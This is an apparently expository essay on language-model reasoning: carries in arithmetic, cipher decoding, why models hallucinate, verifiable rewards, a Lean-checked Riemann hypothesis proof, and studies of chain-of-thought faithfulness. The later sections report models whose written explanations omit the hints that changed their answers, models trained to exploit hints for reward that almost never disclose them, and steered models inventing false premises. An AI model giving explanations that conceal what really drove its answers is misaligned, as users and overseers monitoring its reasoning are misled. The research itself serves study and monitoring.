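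Some models do hold information about carries. According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), the internal states for a given digit of the answer fall into separate groups depending on the incoming carry. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), Dalton also read carries from Olmo-3-7B with probes, but could not reliably control the answer by changing them. He used 64 pairs of sums in which switching the carry should alter exactly one digit. One technique for changing the carry gave the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases for the final model, and another never did. Dalton notes that the carry may be spread across the network, or that he may have intervened in the wrong places.

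An apparent success can also be misleading. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, one method seemed to find the carry in a Llama model's addition, but only on examples where the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer. The method failed completely on random examples that broke this link.

A transformer can still learn the schoolbook method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication represents the carry explicitly if a space comes before each digit of the answer. The paper suggests that large models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required one.

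Dalton also studied carries that the model writes down before it answers. Writing out its working made the final version of Olmo-3-7B 6.2 percentage points more accurate on problems it could finish both with and without working. The final version's working also helped earlier versions of the model more than their own working did. When Dalton blocked attention to the steps that applied a carry, the final version's later predictions changed more than those of the version trained only on example answers. A carry written before the answer can therefore help the model produce that answer, whereas Claude mentioned its carry only after it had written 95.

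## Ciphers, invented facts and checked proofs: when the likely answer is not the correct one

In ordinary text, the likely continuation and the correct one can differ, unlike in random games of Othello. A model may decode a cipher into a fluent sentence that isn't the original message, or give a plausible date that is wrong. Developers can train a model towards the correct answer instead of the likely one if a program can check the result.

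### Decoding a simple cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter of a message with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A reader decodes the message by moving each letter back the same number of places. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

To decode the word "Pbclevtug", the reader moves each letter back 13 places in the alphabet. P is the 16th letter, and 16 − 13 = 3, so it stands for C. The next letter, b, is the 2nd. Since 2 − 13 = −11, the reader adds 26 to get 15, which is O. The remaining letters give P, Y, R, I, G, H and T, so the word is "Copyright".

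In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a sentence for which the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users." GPT-4 wrote "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users." "Prophetic" has nine letters, like "Copyright", but the two words don't have the same letter in any position.

For a systematic test, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely version of each by swapping some words for surprising ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then shuffled the words of that version to make a very unlikely one ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The decoding method is the same for all three. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. It correctly spelled 99.9%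 of a list of single-token words, so an inability to identify the letters in its tokens doesn't explain the errors.

McCoy and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule, a basic rule of probability. Here the input is the coded message and the output is the decoded sentence:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(input | output) measures how well a sentence fits the code, and P(output) measures how likely the sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits a coded message, so the fit should be 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others, and general likelihood should make no difference. But a trained network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly 0. Suppose it puts the fit at 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.01 for a wrong one that is 1,000 times more likely in general. The wrong sentence then comes out about 11 times as probable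 as the correct one, because 0.01 × 1,000 is 10 and 10 / 0.9 is about 11. If the two were equally likely in general, the correct one would be 90 times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training on prediction leads models to behave much as if they did this calculation, not that they carry it out.

In the sensitivity test, the coded letters are the reasons for each letter of the answer, and how ordinary the sentence sounds is irrelevant. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about three-quarters when the sentences became less likely, so it fails the test, though not completely, since it must have used the letters to decode the shuffled sentences it got right. The messages were fully legible, so GPT-4 had no good reason to favor likely sentences, unlike someone reading smudged handwriting. A person who knows the method can apply it to nonsense, though perhaps more slowly.

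The errors are also evidence that GPT-4 wasn't using a general procedure, which would have worked on both common and rare versions of a task. Moving letters back by 2 places is no harder than moving them back by 13, but GPT-4 was much better at the 13-place shift, rot-13, which is about 60 times more common on the internet. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the calculation for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

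GPT-4 had to answer these questions without writing out any working. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought first. Its accuracy on the cipher still rose with the likelihood of the sentence, from 47% for the least likely to 92% for the most likely, but it decoded shuffled sentences nearly as well as GPT-4 had decoded ordinary ones.

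The o1 preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks. Differences reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all began with "i". It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task. Extra working seems to partly offset the pull towards likely text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this pull may affect the working itself, and that having a model run program code for such steps might avoid the problem. The o1 preview is two years old, so its 47% is a poor guide to the accuracy of current models.

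### Why a base model invents facts

Nobody can work out someone's birthday from the question or from general knowledge, whereas a coded message contains everything a reader needs to decode it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce them even if every statement in the training text were true.

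A person's birthday can't be predicted from other people's birthdays, so a model can learn it only if the training text contains it. To estimate how many birthdays are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthday isn't in the training text.

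A base model that imitates its training text will state birthdays as readily as human writers do, even for people whose birthdays are missing from that text. The writers knew the dates, but the model can only guess one of 365, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model's error rate on birthdays should be about 20%. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

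The exact result includes some corrections:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training statements. With only 1,000 statements, the term containing N is larger than 1, so the formula gives no useful lower bound. With 100 million statements, s at 0.2 and δ at 0, there is at least a 99% probability that the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier version of the bound that did not allow for models saying "I don't know".

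The remaining term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. To calculate δ, we take the statements the model gives more than a certain probability and compare their share of the model's output with their share of human text. If the two shares differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, but it would be badly calibrated and would predict human text poorly.

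Any method of imitating the text closely would have this problem. Writing one token at a time doesn't cause it, and people also write one word at a time. The argument assumes that the facts have no pattern, and other errors have other causes. For example, in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly answered 1.

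### What a guess is worth

The bound applies only to base models. A program with a list of facts and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and write "I don't know" to all others. Post-training could move a language model in that direction, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it has had limited success because of how people grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give some.

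Suppose a model's best guess has a probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the guess has an expected score of p, which is more than "I don't know" can earn even if p is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence stated in the question. The expected score of a guess is then:

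p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point if t is 0.5 and 9 points if t is 0.9.

| Answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, 30% likely to be right | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| Guess, 60% likely to be right | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| Guess, 95% likely to be right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

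Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive to guess. Suppose a checker scores answers 1 or 0, and a model answers "I don't know" seven times and makes one lucky guess, for an average score of 0.125. If training weights each answer by how far its score is from the average, it makes the guess more likely, with a weight of 0.875, and each "I don't know" less likely, with a weight of 0.125. Kalai and colleagues base their argument on incentives of this kind, not on an experiment in which different grading reduced guessing.

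Some tests do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* describes one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) developed at the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The test's net score runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*). A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, so the scoring resembles the penalty of 1 in the table. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, which would give it a net score of 58 even if all its other answers were wrong.

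Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The lowest rate it lists is 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. These models rarely guessed when they could not answer a question correctly.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. But to answer the questions it can and decline the rest, a model needs some internal indication of when it is likely to be wrong. Lack of evidence is a good reason to decline, so a model that does this well is sensitive to that reason, unlike a model that habitually guesses.

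### Rewarding the correct answer

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, doubt that a model's answers depend at all on what is true. On their view, a model produces the statement that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon because this is the most common way for the text to continue. A model trained only on astrology would produce plausible astrology. Philosophers of science distinguish between generating a hypothesis and testing it, and Floridi and colleagues think that language models only generate hypotheses, with no external feedback to check them against reality.

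Reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds feedback about correctness to training. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the change as a move from only minimising prediction errors to maximising reward. Suppose 70% of writers give a popular wrong answer to a problem and 30% give the right one. Pretraining pushes the model towards the same proportions, so the wrong answer remains more likely than the right one.

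Now suppose a checker gives the right answer a reward of 1 and the wrong answer a reward of 0. If p is the probability of the right answer, the average update raises that answer's score in proportion to p(1 − p) and lowers the wrong answer's score by the same amount. When p is 0.3, p(1 − p) is 0.21. One full step raises the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.39, and further steps keep raising it towards 1.

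Floridi and colleagues anticipate that developers might connect a model to other systems that check its answers, and say this only proves their point, since the model itself still does no checking. That reply is fair when a model looks something up or uses a calculator. It is weaker when the checker is used in training, because the checker's scores change the model's parameters. The model can then answer new questions without the checker, using what it learned.

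However, the reward depends only on what the checker tests. If the checker tests only the final number, a solution with two errors that cancel out receives the full reward. Proofs allow a much stricter check because a program can examine every step.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that a computer usually does the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if a permitted rule, such as modus ponens, allows it, regardless of how plausible the step sounds.

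Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026, OpenAI released about 290 mathematical results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, as Xena notes, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

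The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. It states that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood series, lie on a single line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

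The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had examined it carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement.
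4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and that, in a separate check, an independently written proof checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results it depends on. On 25 November, researchers at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

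Nobody had published a proof that the model could have copied. Based on what people had written by then, the most likely continuation of "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" would have been a failed attempt, a joke or a remark that no proof was known. The model's proof therefore met an exact standard that the most likely text would have failed.

### How anyone found the steps

The checks establish that each step follows from what came before, but not how Alpöge and Claude found it. With a reliable checker, even a poor source of suggestions can lead to a flawless proof, because the finished proof contains only the attempts that succeeded. If each independent attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

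But trial and error with a checker only partly explains how a proof is found. The kernel rejects invalid steps, but it accepts valid ones whether or not they help prove the theorem, and most don't. If 100 valid steps are available at each point, there are 10⁴⁰ valid sequences of 20 steps. Something other than the kernel had to pick out the promising ones, and that is evidence of sensitivity to what would support the conclusion.

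Alpöge did some of that selection. By his account, he chose the general direction, which combined two ideas from a simpler problem, and Claude then supplied much of the argument and far outpaced him near the end. The proof is therefore not a clean test of what the model can do alone. It also can't settle the cause test, which would take an experiment like the one on 36 + 59, in which researchers changed the internal states behind a particular step and checked whether the step changed.

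The kernel applies its rules to any content, so it does very well on generality. It has the built-in rules that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, but they also require thoughts for the rules to operate on, and few people would say the kernel has thoughts. Boghossian would add that the kernel doesn't take the premises to support the conclusion. Claude helped find steps worth checking, and the rules of logic alone don't determine which steps those are.

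The proof contains a justification for every step, which anyone with a large enough computer can check. But a justification need not describe how its producer reached the result. Carrying the 1, for example, justifies the answer 95 without describing how Claude 3.5 Haiku got it. A readable explanation of the proof is also incomplete. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for mathematicians to say whether it contains ideas they can use elsewhere.

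## Stated reasons and actual causes: hints and trained preferences

Checking whether an explanation names the real cause of an answer requires some independent knowledge of that cause. Researchers learned how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by tracing the calculation inside the model, which takes a lot of work for each prompt. An easier method is to plant a cause in the prompt and see whether the model's explanation mentions it.

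### The hint experiment

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the same question with a cue towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches from C to B, the cue probably caused the change, since nothing else in the prompt differs. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

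An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that led the model to its answer. Suppose researchers add a hint to each of 100 questions, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them. If its chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because an explanation can leave out a hint that had no effect without misleading anyone.

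A few switches may be accidental. If any small change to the prompt altered 6 answers in 100, and a third of those changed to the hinted option, the hint would have caused only 38 of the 40 switches. The true rate of mentioning the hint would then be 8/38, or 21%, if the explanations mentioned it in both accidental cases, and 10/38, or 26%, if they mentioned it in neither. Accidental switches can distort this rate more when the hint changes few answers.

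In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used planted cues to show that a chain of thought can leave out what changed the answer. When the worked examples before a question all had the same answer letter, the models' answers shifted towards that letter, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

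Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning. These models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so it did not favour explanations that disclosed where the answer came from.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the experiment with twelve reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young picked one wrong answer at random and used six hints to steer the models towards it. That took 41,832 runs, including one without a hint for each model and question.

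One hint, which only reordered the options, seldom worked. The other five caused 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these switches. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Young found that a model's size barely predicted its rate. The number of parameters active for each token accounted for only 7% of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more. That may be right, but the study can't separate these influences because its twelve models differ in many ways at once. Even within one family, two DeepSeek models were 15 points apart.

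DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. This doesn't show that the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have applied a broader standard, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

Reasoning models usually produce two texts, a chain of thought and a final answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". These words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

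A user who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. But the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask them to justify it, so a short answer that leaves out the professor isn't a false explanation. The word search is also crude, since its list for one hint includes "evaluation", which can easily appear in a text that ignores the hint.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

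Suppose a chain of thought mentions that the professor favours B, includes a plan to check this, and then gives an argument from chemistry for B. Should it count as faithful if it mentions the hint but presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer?

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 switches in three ways. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases without a match, the rate rose to 82.6%. The 69.7% came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The table compares the last two methods.

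| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question gives B as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission, and it gives B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

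The methods differ most on the professor hint. In 883 cases, only the phrase search and panel counted the explanation as faithful, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%.

The stricter standard suits the report test better, because a text can mention a consideration without offering it as the reason. Davidson's churchgoer could truthfully mention that his mother would be pleased without claiming that he went for her sake. But the strict judge is itself a language model, and Young checked the methods against each other, not against human labels. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also measure faithfulness differently, and no leading developer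 reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### What an omission shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's calculation involves a huge number of interacting parts, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed it. They then replaced each chain of thought that had failed with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so these explanations had helped produce the answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

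Zaman and Srivastava also had the models explain themselves many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, but below 50% for the other two models. They take this as a sign that many single explanations are merely incomplete. But this chance rises quickly with the number of explanations, even when most of them omit the hint. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, though a user normally sees only one explanation. Extra explanations made little difference for hints hidden in data tags or in marks beside the answers.

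Zaman and Srivastava find that a hint can influence a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write down a false boiling point, and that figure then leads it to choose B. They are right that the written reasoning is a cause of the answer. But it would still mislead anyone who wanted to know why the model chose B, because a reader can't see that the false figure came from the professor's opinion.

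*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a different measure. A second model reads the first model's answer and chain of thought for one question, then predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. The score depends on how much the chain of thought improves the prediction. An explanation that cites only chemistry would score badly if the altered question dropped the professor and the first model's answer changed, because the predictor would still expect B. Leaving out something that doesn't affect the answer wouldn't lower the score, so this measure doesn't require deciding what a complete explanation would contain.

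Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, apply a similar idea to each step of the reasoning. If a text derives its fourth step from the second, but the model's probabilities for the fourth step depend mainly on the first, the written argument hides a dependence. They found that hidden dependence behind the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty about that answer, but had no consistent relation to whether it was correct.

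Models may also disclose more when they need their chain of thought to use a hint. A model can take "the answer is B" straight from the prompt, but it may need to write out the steps to decode a hint in cipher. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports this effect across eleven models, though only with simple hints.

### Corrupting a step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in a model's written reasoning to find out when the model needs it. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step and deleted everything after it. They might replace a 2 with a 7, for example, or add a claim that a wrong option was clearly right. The model then had to continue from the altered text. It could follow the error to a wrong answer, point out the error and recover, or reach the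 right answer as if the error weren't there.

The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | Academic subjects | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the written steps had more influence on harder tasks. But the kind of planted error also varied, with altered numbers in the mathematics problems and misleading statements in the other tasks. Jia and Mu therefore put misleading statements into the school mathematics problems given to Gemma, and only 6.5% of continuations went wrong. When they altered numbers in a set of hard arithmetic problems, 64.5% went wrong. Difficulty thus explains much more of the variation than the kind of error does. The DeepSeek model, which is specialised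 for reasoning, followed errors much less often.

Some of the figures are probably too high. Two people read a random sample of Gemma's continuations and judged that it had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning tasks, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for the academic subjects and none for school mathematics, so the three types of task still ranked in the same order.

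A model that follows a planted error is using its written reasoning but failing to check it. A good reasoner would drop the false step, as Gemma usually did in school mathematics. Ignoring the error is therefore no evidence against guidance by reasons, though it does mean that the text didn't determine the answer. For the commitment test, it would matter whether the model noticed the conflict or silently passed over it. The results are close to useless on this point because, among continuations that didn't follow the error, the judge classed anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% as silent, depending on the judge's instructions.

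*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer in 88% of cases, both when judging whether reviews were positive and when solving school mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 0.1% of cases on the reviews and 8.8% on the mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that the answer depends on.

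The deletion test can miss real causes, however. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a review that read "very, very slow", and any one of them alone was enough to produce the answer "negative". Deleting one step leaves the answer unchanged because the other four still produce it, even if the deleted step had contributed.

Basu and Chakraborty describe a third pattern, in which reasoning raises accuracy although single steps hardly matter. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without, but deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed only 1.4% of its answers. On the reviews, the same model scored 3% without reasoning, where guessing would give about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty tried several prompt formats and concluded that formatting wasn't the cause, but it's hard to see what else would make a model do so much worse than chance. Some of Kimi's apparent gain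 from reasoning may come from giving answers that the researchers could score.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is removed, the answer may have been fixed before the model wrote anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for signs of this in five small models by training probes to predict the final yes or no from the internal vector at the last token before the reasoning began. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. On three tasks, such as spotting anachronisms, the probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00. On logical deduction, where most of the models gained from written reasoning, they scored lower, between 0.69 and 0.88.

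Cox and colleagues then pushed the internal vectors towards the opposite answer, a technique called steering. This often flipped the answer, and the written reasoning changed to fit. In one example, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi as implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

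Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. A user asked one model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it treated the volume control as if it could play the song, and set the volume to 100. At the strongest settings, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none.

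Both teams kept steering while the model wrote, so the flips don't prove that the state before the first word would have been enough to determine the answer. Cox and colleagues also found that steering rarely changed a reasoning model's answers. But the invented premises show how a text can fail the report test. Steering pushed the model towards "yes", which led it to write that Messi plays basketball, and a reader would take that claim to be the reason for the "yes".

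In larger models, the pattern again depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they used a probe to predict the final answer and asked another language model whether the text had revealed an answer yet. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became detectable by the probe and in the text at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same contrast, though less sharply.

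Boppana and colleagues also looked at passages where a model backtracks or announces a sudden realisation. These appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially at some point, so they're unlikely to be just a stylistic habit. The evidence was mixed on whether the shift and the passage happened at the same moment.

Settling on an answer early is a problem for the report test only when the explanation that follows gives a basis other than the actual one. Someone who recognises a quotation at once may then say where it comes from, and knowing the source may be exactly how she recognised it.

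### Text as a store of intermediate results

A model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer even when that reasoning doesn't explain the answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to someone whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board has to hold what the person needs to continue, but it doesn't have to record the thinking behind each word. The person could also use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

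Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number comes from multiplying the earlier numbers in pairs from opposite ends of the list and adding the results. For 42, this gives 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. A program that computes 42 this way needs the earlier numbers, and changing one of them would change the result. But a reader can't tell from the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" how the program got 42. The program could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The list would then run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the calculation would still work.

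The example shows how much a model's use of a text could differ from the text's ordinary meaning, but not that this happens in actual models. Jia and Mu's results suggest that models often use the ordinary meaning. When Gemma went wrong after a planted error, its continuation repeated more of the planted words than when it silently passed over the error, as one would expect if it was following the step's English meaning. Levy and colleagues have a stronger case that the written reasoning is incomplete, because each token comes after a long internal calculation and the text shows only the result.

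### Preferences with known weights

Hint experiments test whether a model mentions a cause without being asked about it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models directly about causes the researchers had trained into them.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. Each kind of decision had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height, −50 for floor area and 0 for the rest, with every attribute measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A flat that scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.7 for floor area gets 72 − 35 = 37 points. A second flat, with scores of 0.4 and 0.1, gets 32 − 5 = 27 points, so Macbeth chooses the first.

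Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without including the weights in the training examples. The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights those choices implied. These estimates closely matched the intended weights, with a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

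In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. GPT-4o's reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it was using, which means the two sets of numbers shared about 29% of their variation (0.54 squared). The researchers then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half.

| What the reports were about | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
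|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from the training choices | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The second row covers 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had not been trained on these choices and relied on preferences they already had. Training in self-report still helped, so the models hadn't merely learned to report preference weights instilled by training.

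The models would have had trouble working out their trained weights without some access to their own processes. Common sense wouldn't have helped, because Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. When the original models were asked the same questions before any fine-tuning, their reports had almost no correlation with those weights (0.10 and −0.01). The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, since they never made a choice and reported a weight in the same conversation.

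Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that a third possibility remains open. Training on Macbeth's choices may have made the model both choose low floor area and write "low floor area" when asked what matters to Macbeth. The report would then be accurate even though nothing in the model had examined how it chooses. Similarly, a person who grows up among tea drinkers might learn both to order tea and to say that she likes it.

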